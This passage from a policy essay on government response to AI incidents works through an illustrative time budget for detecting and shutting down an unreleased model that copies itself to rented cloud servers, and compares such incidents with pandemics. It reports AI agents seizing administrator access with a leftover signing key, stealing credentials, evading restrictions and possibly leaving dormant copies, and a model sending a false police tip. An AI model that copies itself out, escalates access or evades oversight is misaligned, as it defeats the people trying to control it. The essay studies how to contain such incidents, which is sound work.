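Publishing the findings could help an attacker. Mengesha and colleagues reply that an attacker could work out most of the gaps anyway, which is probably true of missing laws but less true of a weakness in a particular network. An auditor could publish how many findings are unresolved and how old they are, and show the details only to people with clearance.

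Tracking can also reward agencies for paperwork rather than for fixing problems. CDC satisfied all six of the inspector general's recommendations without having to rehearse producing an unfamiliar test. A finding from an AI exercise should therefore stay open until a later exercise shows that officials have fixed the problem.

### An illustrative time budget

Mengesha and colleagues mention a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Suppose the developer discovers this and tells the government. The illustrative budget below counts hours from the moment the copy starts running.

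| Step | What has to happen | Present arrangements | Prepared government | Prepared government and a second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices the copy, and the company reports it | 72 | 72 | 24 |
| Assess | Officials confirm what it is, where it is and what it can do | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Authorise | Someone approves a shutdown | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| Act | The cloud company disconnects the machines | 4 | 2 | 2 |
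| Total | | 124 | 79 | 31 |

The 72-hour figure is how long the UK AI Security Institute took to notice its own incident in July. The authorisation times are loosely based on two emergencies that Ortega describes, and the other numbers are guesses. American aviation officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001, and Soviet authorities took 36 hours to evacuate the town nearest Chernobyl. Both periods included some detection and assessment.

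Under present arrangements, detection takes three days, or 58 per cent of the total time. After the company reports the copy, authorisation is the longest step, taking 36 of the remaining 52 hours. A prepared government would save 45 hours, but detection would then account for 91 per cent of the time left. A second detector would save another 48 hours. These numbers are invented, and the two savings are too close to show which matters more, but speeding up government alone would leave most of the delay in place. Detection could also take much longer than three days, as it did when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police.

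If the copies doubled every 12 hours, the formula used earlier for an epidemic gives about 1,300 copies after 124 hours, 96 after 79 hours and six after 31 hours. But they might not multiply at all, because each copy needs powerful computers that someone has to pay for.

Officials could approve a shutdown in an hour only if they had settled beforehand who makes the decision and whom to call. They might not need a legal order, because cloud companies can usually suspend a customer who breaks the rules in their contracts. The government could therefore arrange for the main providers to act on a verified call from a named office. Providers would want protection from lawsuits in case the call was a mistake, and a provider abroad might refuse to act.

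Disconnecting the machines might not end the incident. Gruetzemacher warns that a system might leave dormant copies elsewhere, in which case officials who lifted the restrictions too soon would have to start over. Something similar happened inside OpenAI on 19 July, when a model in a separate test found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. Searching for anything left behind could take weeks, and the budget does not cover it.

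### Where the comparison with a pandemic fails

An AI incident could grow much faster than an epidemic. During a four-hour delay, an epidemic that doubles every three days grows by about 4 per cent, but an incident that doubles every hour grows to 16 times its size. At that speed, even a well-run approval process would be too slow, so officials would have to decide in advance what to automate. But an AI incident is easier to handle in one respect, because people can switch off a computer if they know which one is involved.

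The knowledge needed for a response is also harder to share in an AI incident. Once China had published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence, laboratories elsewhere could design tests without a sample of the virus. Nobody could safely publish an escaped model for outsiders to study, because that would create more copies. Inspectors based at AI companies would give the government some knowledge of its own. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear regulator based at least two of its staff at every plant. AI inspectors might come to share the views of the company they work in, so a government would need to rotate them.

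Government agencies have few routine AI incidents to learn from, whereas the CDC's influenza laboratory makes a new test every year. Near-misses could provide some of that experience if companies reported them. South Korea had few Zika cases in 2016, but the procedures it wrote for them saved weeks in its response to COVID-19 in 2020.

The most important difference may be that an AI system can react to the response. A virus evolves, but it can't read an alert or steal the password to a monitoring tool. Gruetzemacher's two kinds of response depend on knowing whether the system is resisting, which may be unclear on the first day. OpenAI said its agents were only trying to complete the test, but they stole credentials and evaded restrictions much as a human intruder would.

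Responders should assume that the AI system can see everything on any network it has entered, so they should coordinate by other means. They may also need to cut off all its access at once, because cutting it off in steps would give it time to adapt. But if the alarm is false, a sudden, complete shutdown is the most damaging response.
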